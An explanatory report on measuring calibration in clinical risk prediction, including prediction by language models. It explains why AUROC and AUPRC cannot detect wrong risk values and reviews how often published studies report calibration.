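# Measuring calibration in clinical risk prediction with language models: what AUROC misses and which measures to use

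## Predicted risks and how language models produce them

A clinical prediction model takes information about a patient and returns the probability of an outcome. *Will large language models transform clinical prediction?* (Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues, 2025) divides these models into diagnostic models, which estimate whether the patient has a condition now, and prognostic models, which estimate whether something will happen later. Most are equations or machine-learning programs that use a fixed list of measurements, such as age and blood pressure. Recently, researchers have also built them from large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict missing or following words.

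Suppose a 55-year-old woman has a blood pressure of 134/84 mm Hg and no heart disease, diabetes or kidney disease. She has stage 1 hypertension, the mildest grade. Her doctor uses the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations to estimate her 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease and gets 8%. US guidelines recommend blood-pressure drugs for patients like her at a risk of 7.5% or higher (Eaton, 2025, *Top Things to Know*), so the doctor offers a prescription. At 6% she would not have met that criterion. If only 4 in every 100 people with an estimate of 8% went on to have a cardiovascular event within 10 years, many of them would be taking a daily drug for roughly half the benefit their doctors expected.

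A patient's predicted risk also depends on which model produces it. For cholesterol, US guidance now recommends drug treatment at a 10-year risk of 5% or more and calls it reasonable from 3%, according to Khan and Eaton in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. These thresholds go with the newer PREVENT equations. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026) shows that PREVENT's estimates are about 40–50% lower than those of the older equations. A man with a risk of 4% on the new equations would have had about 7% or 8% on the old ones, with no change in his health, so the thresholds had to change with the equations. PREVENT is not a language model, but a language model's risk estimate would be used in the same way in this kind of decision.

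### Terms and validation

The *event* is the outcome a model predicts, such as death within 30 days. Researchers code it 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. *Prevalence* is the share of patients in a dataset who have the event. The *predicted risk* is the probability of the event a model gives for one patient. The *decision threshold* is the predicted risk at or above which a clinician would act, which is 7.5% in the blood-pressure case.

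*Discrimination* is how well a model gives higher risks to patients who have the event than to those who do not. Studies usually report it as AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the event gets a higher score than a random patient without it. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. Calibration is a property of groups, because one woman given a risk of 8% will either have a heart attack or stroke or not, and her outcome can't show whether 8% was right. A model can also discriminate perfectly and still give everyone a risk that is too high, as *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* points out in its review of heart-surgery risk scores.

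Evidence that a model is well calibrated applies only to patients like those it was tested on. *Internal validation* tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data, either by holding some back or by repeatedly resampling the data. *External validation* tests it on patients from elsewhere, such as another hospital system. Testing on later patients from the same hospital falls between the two.

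*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in intensive care without using a language model. Its training gave deaths and survivals equal weight, although deaths are much rarer. This inflated the predicted risks, so the researchers fitted a correction on patients from one hospital. On other patients from that hospital, the calibration slope was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 means that the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. On patients from a separate intensive-care database, the slope was 0.72, which means that high risks were predicted too high and low risks too low.

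### Four ways to get a risk from a language model

A language model's basic output is a probability for each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could fill a given place in a text. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, stress that this is a distribution over words, not clinical outcomes. Researchers have four main ways to get the probability of a clinical outcome from a language model.

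One way to predict risk with a language model is to train a classifier on top of it. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built NYUTron at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. They first trained a language model to fill in masked words in 7.25 million clinical notes. They then replaced the word-predicting layer with a new output layer and trained the whole model on discharge notes labelled by whether the patient was readmitted within 30 days. Given a new discharge note, NYUTron returns a probability of readmission. A variant that needs less computation, usually called linear probing (*CEHR-XGPT*, 2025), leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers use the model to turn each patient's record into a list of numbers, then fit a simple classifier to those lists.

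This route is the most likely of the four to produce an event rate, because training fits the scores to real outcomes in the training data. But the scores won't match the actual event rate if the developers rebalance that data, as in the intensive-care model, or if the event is rarer at a hospital where the model is later used.

Such an error is easy to miss because some uses of a risk do not depend on its size. Jiang and colleagues set NYUTron to flag any patient with a predicted risk of 0.07 or more, a cut-off that caught over 80% of readmissions in their validation data. When they ran it on 29,286 discharges in early 2022, it flagged 2,692 of the 3,271 patients who were readmitted, and these made up about a fifth of all flagged patients. If every predicted risk had been half as large, a cut-off of 0.035 would have flagged exactly the same people. The 7.5% threshold for blood pressure cannot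 be adjusted in this way. It was based partly on the patients enrolled in trials and on evidence of net benefit, so it makes sense only if 7.5% is a real event rate.

**The probability of an answer token.** This route needs no outcome data. Researchers describe the patient in words, ask a question with fixed answers, and record the probability that the model assigns to each answer. Gao and colleagues asked whether the patient had a given diagnosis, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token, and a formula called softmax turns the two logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

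p(yes) = exp(ℓ_yes / T) / [exp(ℓ_yes / T) + exp(ℓ_no / T)]

Here ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the logits, and T is the temperature, which controls how extreme the probabilities are. Suppose the logits are 1 for yes and 2 for no. The predicted risk is 27% with T = 1 and 38% with T = 2. The order of patients from low to high risk is the same at both temperatures. Unless someone fits T to real outcomes, there is no reason for either figure to match an event rate.

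The wording of the answers matters too. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) used HIGH and LOW as the answers, added up the probabilities of different spellings of each, and took the share that went to HIGH. The paper fairly describes this share as the model's relative preference between two responses, which is very different from a death rate. Gao and colleagues got token probabilities between 0.323 and 0.337 throughout, although 43% of their patients had sepsis and only 11% had heart failure.

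Letting the model reason in writing before it answers can make its answer probability a worse estimate of risk. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, had gpt-oss-120b reason before predicting whether each of 3,228 hospital patients would die in hospital. The probability of the chosen answer never fell below 0.9998. Much of the written reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which nearly determines the answer token that follows.

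The simplest way to get a risk estimate from a language model is to ask for a percentage. This works with any chatbot, including those that don't give users access to token probabilities. In an early test, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 GPT-4 answers per case with the estimates of 553 clinicians. For a patient with possible pneumonia, before any test, the reference range was 25–42%. GPT-4's median answer was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%.

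A language model writes a percentage by generating tokens that are a likely continuation of the text, without counting similar patients. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, found that models usually gave probabilities to the nearest tenth. A model that rounds patient risks this way cannot give anyone a risk just above or just below 7.5%.

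**The share of repeated samples.** A language model can give different outputs for the same input, so researchers can run it many times and use the share of outputs that predict an event as its risk. In one of their tests, Jang and colleagues took the risk of death to be the fraction of 10 responses that predicted it. This fraction measures how consistent the answers are, which is different from the patient's risk. For example, a model that always correctly picks the likelier outcome would predict death in all 10 responses for a patient with a 60% risk and in none for a patient with a 40% risk.

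Simulating patient timelines avoids that problem. Some models, such as Foresight and ETHOS, are designed like language models but learn from sequences of medical events, including diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. Given a patient's history, such a model can generate many possible futures. In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Bedi, Fries and Shah give the example of a reported readmission risk of 60% when 60 of 100 futures include a readmission. They warn that this is a frequency among simulated patients and may not hold among real ones.

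Counting also limits precision. If an event appears in 7.5% of a patient's simulated futures in the long run, a batch of 100 will usually give an estimate between about 2% and 13%. The problem is worse for rare events. *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) considers an event that affects 1 patient in 10,000, and a patient at ten times that risk. The chance that 100 simulated futures contain no event is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%, so this patient will usually get a score of zero, the same as most other patients.

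Simulation can nonetheless produce well-calibrated risks. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports a ratio of observed to expected events close to 1 for every selected event, with no correction afterwards. Checking whether a simulation is miscalibrated still requires comparing its predictions with real outcomes.

### Confidence in an answer and risk to a patient

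Research on language models often uses "calibration" to describe a model's confidence in its answers rather than a patient's predicted risk. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the field's usual definition, that a model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found that all nine models they tested on medical licensing questions stated a confidence above 80% whether their answers were right or wrong. Gu and colleagues' study is also of this kind, despite "predictions" in its title, because its data consist of exam questions and questions about what a patient's notes contain. Such studies test whether a model's confidence is a guide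 to its mistakes, not whether a patient with a stated 10% risk of dying has a 10% chance of dying.

A model's confidence can be well calibrated even when its predicted risks for patients are not. With a yes-or-no outcome, confidence is the larger of the two probabilities, so a 30% risk and a 70% risk both count as 70% confidence. For example, a model might predict a 30% risk for every patient in one group, where 10% have the event, and a 70% risk for every patient in a second group of the same size, where 50% have it. The answer "no" is right for 90% of the first group, and "yes" is right for 50% of the second. Average accuracy is 70%, which matches the stated confidence, but the predicted risk is 20 percentage points too high in both groups.

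Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, measured the calibration of both answer confidence and predicted risk in one model, which answers a structured question in a single pass without writing text. On three sets of medical questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 to 6 percentage points. For death in hospital, the average gap between predicted risk and observed rate was 29 points. The model's mean predicted risk was 31%, about 12 times the observed death rate of 2.6%. Its AUROC on the same task was 0.926, higher than a conventional model's trained on hospital records.

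One likely reason is that medical knowledge can settle the answer to an exam question, while whether a patient will die is still uncertain when the model makes its prediction. The right probability depends heavily on how common death is among similar patients at that hospital, and a prompt describing one patient does not contain that information. The rest of this report is about predicted risk, meaning the chance that a patient will have an event.

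### The MIMIC datasets

Many of the studies use MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), a family of datasets containing anonymised records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers intensive care. MIMIC-IV is newer and also covers other hospital stays, and companion sets add emergency visits (MIMIC-IV-ED) and the text of clinical notes (MIMIC-IV-Note). The data are free, but researchers must obtain credentials through PhysioNet, an online archive of medical research data. The version that Lee and colleagues used holds records of 299,712 patients, and the emergency set holds 425,087 visits.

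Studies that use the same dataset are easier to compare, but they can still differ because each team selects its own patients and defines its own events. In the MIMIC-III notes that Jiang and colleagues prepared, 6% of patients were readmitted within 30 days. The rate was 20% in Lee and colleagues' MIMIC-IV data and 11% among the New York patients on whom Jiang and colleagues ran NYUTron. A model perfectly calibrated on one of these groups would probably be miscalibrated on the other two.

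All MIMIC records come from one hospital, so a study that trains and tests on MIMIC is an internal validation, however many patients it includes. A language model's developers may also have used MIMIC text before the test. Lee and colleagues, for example, adapted their model on MIMIC-IV notes and then tested it on MIMIC-IV patients, so even their results without outcome labels come from a model already exposed to that hospital's records.

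## Reviews and reporting guidelines: which measures published studies use

Lee and colleagues reported that their model had a high AUROC but that its predicted risks were about 12 times too high on average. Most studies of clinical prediction models contain no calibration result, so their readers could not spot such an error. The evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the studies on a topic and record the same facts about each one.

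### Counts from machine-learning studies

*Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review of which measures studies report. It screened a random sample of PubMed search results for machine-learning prediction models published in 2018 and 2019 in any field of medicine. Of the 152 studies that qualified, 124 (82%) reported measures such as sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom a model flags, and 106 (70%) reported discrimination, but only 19 (12.5%) reported calibration.

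*Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 62 cancer studies published between January and early September 2019. Of these, 47 (76%) reported discrimination and 11 (18%) reported calibration. Ten studies included a calibration plot, but only four of those also gave the calibration slope and intercept. One study used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which does not show how large the miscalibration is or whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

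These cancer studies also did not use calibration to choose between models. Of the 30 that named a best model among several, 28 chose it by AUROC, net benefit or classification measures such as accuracy. Four studies changed the mix of patients in their training data to make events less rare. This distorts predicted risks, as giving deaths and survivals equal weight did in the intensive-care model. None of the four then checked calibration or corrected the risks.

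Reviews of single diseases or outcomes found that 15% to 45% of studies reported calibration results. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* covers models that predict sudden kidney damage one or two days ahead, and *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* covers hospital admission for physical illness. *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community*, *Survey and Evaluation of Hypertension Machine Learning Research* and *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* cover conditions of the heart and blood vessels.

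| Review | Scope | Share with calibration | What the reviewers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 152 studies, all fields, 2018–2019 | 12.5% | Calibration among the stated performance measures |
| *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* | 13 studies, 2021–2026 | 15% | A calibration result; a Brier score alone did not count |
| Dhiman and colleagues | 62 cancer studies, 2019 | 18% | A plot, a slope and intercept, or a test |
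| *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* | 116 studies | 24% | Use of a calibration method |
| *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community* | 33 models | 33% | Any assessment of calibration |
| *Survey and Evaluation of Hypertension Machine Learning Research* | 63 studies | 40% | A plot, a test or a Brier score |
| *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* | 69 studies | 45% | Any calibration metric |

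These percentages don't form a trend, because the reviewers studied different fields and counted different things. For example, one kidney study reported a Brier score, which mixes calibration with discrimination, but no other calibration result. The kidney reviewers listed its calibration as not reported, while the hypertension reviewers would have counted it. Even with the loosest definitions, more than half of the studies reported no calibration measure, but every kidney and heart-valve study reported discrimination.

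*Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* brings together 33 systematic reviews of models that predict patient outcomes or warn of deterioration. The reviews mostly reported AUROC, with values from about 0.54 to 0.99, and rarely covered calibration.

### Language-model studies

Reviewers of language-model studies have mostly described the calibration problem without counting the studies affected. In a commentary with no tally of studies, Yildiz and colleagues list poor calibration as an open problem, along with limited external validation and weak methods for predicting when an event will happen. They argue partly that language models are often very confident in wrong answers, but this concerns confidence in an answer rather than a patient's risk.

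*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review, describes calibration reporting as inconsistent. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* covers 41 papers found in searches up to August 2025, and the performance measures it names are AUROC, AUPRC and F1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how well a model identifies patients who have the event without flagging many who don't. F1 measures this at a single cut-off.

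A wider review of language models in health care is of limited use here. In *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, Bedi, Liu and colleagues found that researchers rarely tested the models on real patient data. Their scheme for sorting evaluations includes the heading "calibration and uncertainty", which *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, a paper that adopts the scheme, defines as agreement between a model's confidence and its correctness. A count under that heading would mix confidence in exam answers with predicted patient risks.

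In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared language models with conventional models at predicting death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. They call this kind of task "risk probability assessment", and in the tests on clinical notes they prompted the models for a probability between 0 and 1. But they scored the answers only by AUROC and AUPRC, which depend only on how the model ranks patients. DeepSeek-R1, with no training for the task, reached an AUROC of 0.976 for death, against 0.915 for the best older language model that the team had trained for it. The notes were discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so some may have hinted at the outcome.

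Zhu and colleagues could have roughly checked calibration by comparing each model's average predicted risk with the death rate in their test set, where 17 of 200 patients (8.5%) died. With so few deaths, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. The check would have shown that an average predicted risk of 31%, which Lee and colleagues found in their model, was too high, but it could not have shown this for an average of 11%.

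*EHR-R1* (2025) describes a language model built to analyse health records. Its developers scored risk prediction by AUROC, explaining that they "follow prior work".

Other teams have shown that calibration can be reported for language models. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* compares GPT models with conventional ones on records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and MIMIC-IV, and reports both performance and calibration. Zhu and colleagues cite this study as an example of the assumption that language models do worse, which they dispute using measures of discrimination alone.

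*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) reports the Brier score and expected calibration error as well as AUROC. It also includes a baseline that predicts the event rate in the training data for every case. This baseline cannot rank cases, so its AUROC is 0.5, but it is well calibrated on average if the event rate stays the same. A model needs to beat it on more than one measure to be useful.

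### Why researchers prefer AUROC

AUROC is one number on a fixed scale, so researchers can put many models in one table and reviewers can pool results across papers. Intensive-care reviews that pooled AUROC usually found a value between the high 0.7s and the low 0.8s. Calibration is harder to pool. *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk* covers seven studies, and its reviewers could not pool calibration because the studies reported it inconsistently and often incompletely. This probably encourages researchers to keep relying on AUROC, since a team comparing its model with earlier ones will find an AUROC in most of the earlier papers and often no other measure.

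AUROC also works on scores that are not meaningful probabilities. Zhu and colleagues compared language models with conventional models on structured records, training some of the conventional models on only 10 patients, five with the event and five without. Such a sample tends to inflate predicted risks, but AUROC does not measure this inflation, so they could compare the two kinds of model without first correcting the probabilities.

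Small test sets are another obstacle. Among the cancer studies that Dhiman and colleagues reviewed, the median validation set had 50 events, too few for a precise calibration curve.

A ranking is enough for some purposes, such as NYUTron's readmission flags. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), calibration matters when a clinician sees the probability or when it determines the next step in a patient's care. Reporting only AUROC is therefore hard to defend in a paper that describes its model as an aid to treatment decisions.

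### What the guidelines require

TRIPOD, published in 2015, is a checklist of 22 items to report in a paper on a prediction model. One item is "Specification of all measures used to assess model performance". The form that reviewers use to score papers against TRIPOD has separate entries for discrimination and calibration under this item, so a paper that reports only AUROC fails it. Of the 152 studies that Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed, 19 passed and the same number reported calibration, so none of the studies that failed reported calibration.

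TRIPOD+AI followed in 2024. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* describes it as 27 main items that apply to any prediction model, regardless of method. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* states that TRIPOD+AI requires authors to report calibration. Yildiz and colleagues recommend TRIPOD-LLM, a version for language-model studies. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* scored kidney-medicine studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they often left out details of their data, prompts and model setup.

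Authors must follow a TRIPOD checklist only if a journal, funder or employer requires it, and few studies report doing so. In Andaur Navarro and colleagues' review, 5 of 152 studies stated that they followed TRIPOD. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, 11 of 91 studies mentioned it, although 79% of the 91 were published after TRIPOD. Yildiz and colleagues say that almost no language-model prediction study cites any reporting guideline.

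Reporting is also incomplete. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* covers 53 studies. On average, studies using conventional statistics met 38% of TRIPOD's items, and studies using machine learning met 28% of TRIPOD+AI's. The comparison is a little unfair to machine learning because the checklists differed and TRIPOD+AI appeared after most of the pandemic.

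Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a model's development was sound and whether its performance results are likely to be biased, whereas TRIPOD covers what authors report. More than 100 experts helped choose PROBAST+AI's questions through surveys, and a final meeting of 26 people settled disputed points (Moons, Damen and colleagues, *PROBAST+AI*, 2025). Several of its creators also worked on the reviews by Andaur Navarro, Dhiman and their colleagues, so much of the evidence of poor practice and the main tool for judging it come from one research community.

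The tool has 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it. One evaluation question is whether researchers assessed performance appropriately, "for example, calibration, discrimination, and net benefit". The tool does not specify a calibration measure, but STRATOS, an international group of statisticians, has addressed that choice separately. One development question is whether researchers recalibrated a model after using methods to correct for rare events. The answer would be "no" for the four cancer studies that had changed their patient mix.

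A "no" answer does not automatically lead to a bad rating, because the reviewer makes an overall judgement. Moons and colleagues suggest that journal editors and funders should recommend or require the tool.

Reviews differ in how severely they rate studies that leave out calibration. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* cites a review of COVID-19 models that rated all 57 machine-learning studies at high risk of bias, partly because they had not reported calibration. The heart-valve reviewers rated 81% of the studies they reviewed as "unclear", mostly because of missing calibration or poor handling of missing data.

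### Unreported calibration and bad calibration

A model may be well calibrated even if its developers never reported calibration. Only two of the 13 kidney studies had a calibration result. In one, the predicted risks agreed well with outcomes at every hospital, and in the other they were too high. Neither result shows which is more typical of the other 11.

Published calibration results are probably better than the missing ones, because researchers can choose what to publish. In the suicide and self-harm review, a few teams said they had assessed calibration but gave no results. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* rates three of its five leading models as well calibrated and one as moderately calibrated, and has no calibration result for the fifth. The developers of three of the four models with results had corrected the probabilities, which suggests they were already paying attention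 to calibration.

The counts from 2018 and 2019 are also weak evidence of whether today's language models give accurate risks. Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed models trained on patients with known outcomes. A chatbot that writes a percentage may have had no such training, so its risks could be much further from real event rates.

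## The mathematical argument: why AUROC cannot detect wrong risk values

Even a very high AUROC does not make badly wrong risks unlikely, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks.

### Counting pairs

To compute AUROC, researchers pair every patient who had the event with every patient who did not. A pair scores 1 if the patient with the event has the higher predicted risk, ½ if the two risks are equal, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average score over all pairs:

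AUROC = (C + ½T) / (n₁ × n₀)

Here C is the number of correctly ordered pairs, T is the number of tied pairs, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with and without the event. Perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give about 0.5. AUROC is also the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which gives it its name. This curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (the share of patients without the event whom a model flags) at every possible cut-off.

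Suppose we replace every risk r with g(r), where g is strictly increasing (a higher input always gives a higher output). For two patients with risks a and b, g(a) is greater than g(b) exactly when a is greater than b, and g(a) equals g(b) exactly when a equals b. Every pair therefore keeps its score, so C, T and AUROC stay the same. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof. The whole ROC curve also stays the same, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) notes.

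*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), the STRATOS group's guidance on performance measures, uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, its AUROC was 0.91. At the 10% threshold it flagged 578 women, including 414 of those with cancer. Dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no estimate would then exceed 1%, so the model would flag nobody and miss all 434 cancers.

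Changing a language model's temperature, as in the earlier example with "yes" and "no" answers, is also a strictly increasing transformation of the risks, so it does not change AUROC.

### Two models with the same AUROC

This example uses 1,000 invented patients in three groups. Model A predicts each patient's true risk, and Model B predicts 2.25 to 10 times the true risk. In each group, the proportion of patients who have the event equals the true risk, so chance does not affect the comparison.

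| Group | Patients | True risk | Events | No event | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 2% | 14 | 686 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| High | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| All | 1,000 | 7.4% | 74 | 926 | mean 0.074 | mean 0.33 |

There are 74 × 926 = 68,524 pairs. Both models put the groups in the same order, so this count applies to both:

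| | 686 low-risk patients without the event | 180 middle-risk patients without it | 60 high-risk patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 low-risk patients with the event | 9,604 ties | 2,520 wrong | 840 wrong |
| 20 middle-risk patients with it | 13,720 correct | 3,600 ties | 1,200 wrong |
| 40 high-risk patients with it | 27,440 correct | 7,200 correct | 2,400 ties |

There are 48,360 correctly ordered pairs and 15,604 ties, which count as half, so AUROC is (48,360 + 7,802) / 68,524, or 0.82, for both models. Yet Model B's risks add up to 330 expected events, and only 74 patients had an event.

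Model A's AUROC of 0.82 is well short of 1, but no model with the same information about these patients could be expected to do better. Some patients with a 2% risk have the event and most patients with a 40% risk do not, so even the true risks rank some patients who have the event below some who do not. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) gives the highest AUROC that a perfectly calibrated model can reach in different populations. It is 0.83 if true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and 0.63 if they cluster around 10%. An AUROC of 0.82 could therefore come from a model that nobody could improve or from one whose risks are several times too high.

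Van Calster and colleagues describe AUROC as "semi-proper", meaning that no model can have a higher expected AUROC than the true risks, but a model with wrong risks in the right order can have the same expected AUROC.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how far apart two risks are. Cook points out that separating a patient at 1.0% from one at 1.1% can count as much as separating one at 5% from one at 20%, although only the second difference is likely to affect treatment. In the Women's Health Study, which followed 26,901 women for about 10 years, a model using age, blood pressure and smoking had an AUROC of 0.76. Adding any one of three cholesterol measures raised it only to 0.77, although each was a highly significant predictor of cardiovascular disease.

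The null model predicts the prevalence, 7.4% here, for every patient. It is well calibrated on average but cannot rank patients. All 68,524 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Cook describes the opposite failure, a model that assigns a risk of 0.52 to everyone with the disease and 0.51 to everyone without it. Its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities are of little use to a doctor deciding whom to treat.

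*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes calibration and discrimination as "fully orthogonal". This is right in that a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. But they are not completely independent, because a model can be perfect on both only if every patient's true risk is 0 or 100%.

Rounding is not a strictly increasing transformation, so it can give patients with different risks the same number and lower AUROC. Suppose a model predicts 10% for both the low and middle groups and 40% for the high group. The 13,720 correctly ranked pairs between the low and middle groups become ties, as do 2,520 wrongly ranked pairs, and AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.74. Language models that give probabilities to the nearest tenth, as Gu and colleagues found, can lose AUROC in this way. The loss comes from the ties, so AUROC would still be 0.74 if the two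 predictions were 60% and 90%.

### AUPRC depends on order too

Some studies report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, alongside AUROC. The curve plots *precision* (positive predictive value), the share of flagged patients who have the event, against *recall* (sensitivity) as the cut-off falls.

In the example, flagging only the high group gives a precision of 40% and a recall of 54%. Adding the middle group gives 20% and 81%, and flagging everyone gives 7.4% and 100%. Average precision, a common way to calculate AUPRC, weights each precision by the recall gained at that step:

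0.54 × 0.40 + 0.27 × 0.20 + 0.19 × 0.074 = 0.28

A strictly increasing transformation does not change which patients are in the top 100 or the top 300, so average precision is 0.28 for both models. Reporting AUPRC as well as AUROC adds information about the ranking, but not about whether the predicted risks are correct.

Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on prevalence. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) explains that random scores give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. An average precision of 0.28 is therefore well above chance when 7.4% of patients have the event, but it would be below chance if 50% did.

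### The dispute over rare events

Suppose the 1,000-patient example had ten times as many patients without the event, in the same proportions across the three groups. The prevalence would fall from 7.4% to 0.8%. AUROC would still be 0.82, because the numerator and denominator of the formula would both be ten times as large. But the high group would have 640 patients and still 40 events. Staff would have to check 16 of them on average to find each event, up from 2.5, and average precision would drop from 0.28 to 0.04.

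Critics of AUROC object that it hides this difference. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that ROC plots can mislead when most patients do not have the event, because readers misinterpret specificity (the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag). *The precision: recall curve overcame the optimism of the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Ozenne, Subtil and Maucort-Boulch, 2015) reports that AUPRC had a correlation of 0.995 with positive predictive value, compared with 0.724 for AUROC, and recommends AUPRC for uncommon and rare diseases.

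*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau et al., 2015) applies the criticism to hospital wards, where about 2 patients in 100 deteriorate each day. It compares two invented warning scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93 and catches 85% of deteriorations, but staff would assess nine patients for each one who is really deteriorating. The second has an AUROC of 0.88 and catches 70%, but staff would assess only three patients for each true alarm. A ward with few nurses might reasonably prefer the second score. The paper recommends reporting sensitivity together with positive predictive value or the number of alerts at each usable cut-off, which is more direct than AUPRC.

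Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC is not misleading for rare events, because it measures only how well a model separates patients with and without the event. They say that critics confuse how rare an event is with how harmful mistakes are. A rare event may or may not be very harmful to miss. They also object that AUPRC ignores true negatives, the patients a model correctly does not flag, and that it has no clear interpretation.

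Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested the claim that rare events inflate AUROC. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on datasets of 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three prevalences, while its AUPRC changed greatly. In one example, the same point on a ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. The simulations assume that prevalence changes while the score distributions of positive and negative cases stay the same, but both distributions may differ between real hospitals.

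McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show mathematically how the two measures differ when no scores are tied. For each patient with the event, set the cut-off t at that patient's score and find the false-positive rate, FPR(t). Averaging over these patients gives:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / share of patients scoring above t]

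AUPRC divides the false positive rate at each cut-off t by the share of patients who score above t, so false positives count more at high cut-offs, where that share is small. Correcting the order of two wrongly ranked neighbouring patients raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPRC more near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter, whatever the prevalence. They recommend AUROC for general comparisons between models and for screening, where missed cases are harmful. AUPRC suits searches for a few promising candidates, such as drug molecules to test, where false positives are expensive.

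They also warn that selecting models by AUPRC can favour patient groups with higher prevalence. In a simulation with event rates of 5% in one group and 1% in another, improving AUPRC mostly improved the ranking within the 5% group. Their literature search found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, of which 167 cited no source.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* still treats AUPRC as essential, partly because of its results for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.74, AUPRC was between 0.41 and 0.45 at a prevalence of about 21%, and sensitivity at the default threshold was only 7–8%. The low sensitivity is the most alarming result for a clinician, but AUPRC does not show it, because sensitivity at a fixed threshold depends on the size of the scores and AUPRC depends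 only on their order.

The critics are right that a ward needs to know how many of its alarms will be false, which AUROC can't show. But the dispute has little bearing on calibration. In the example with ten times as many patients without the event, Model A's unchanged risks would predict about 575 events among 9,334 patients, when only 74 had one. AUROC would not change. Average precision would fall to 0.04 and stay there even if the risks were corrected with a strictly increasing function. A drop in AUPRC at a new hospital therefore does not show that the risks are wrong, and correcting them this way would not reverse it.

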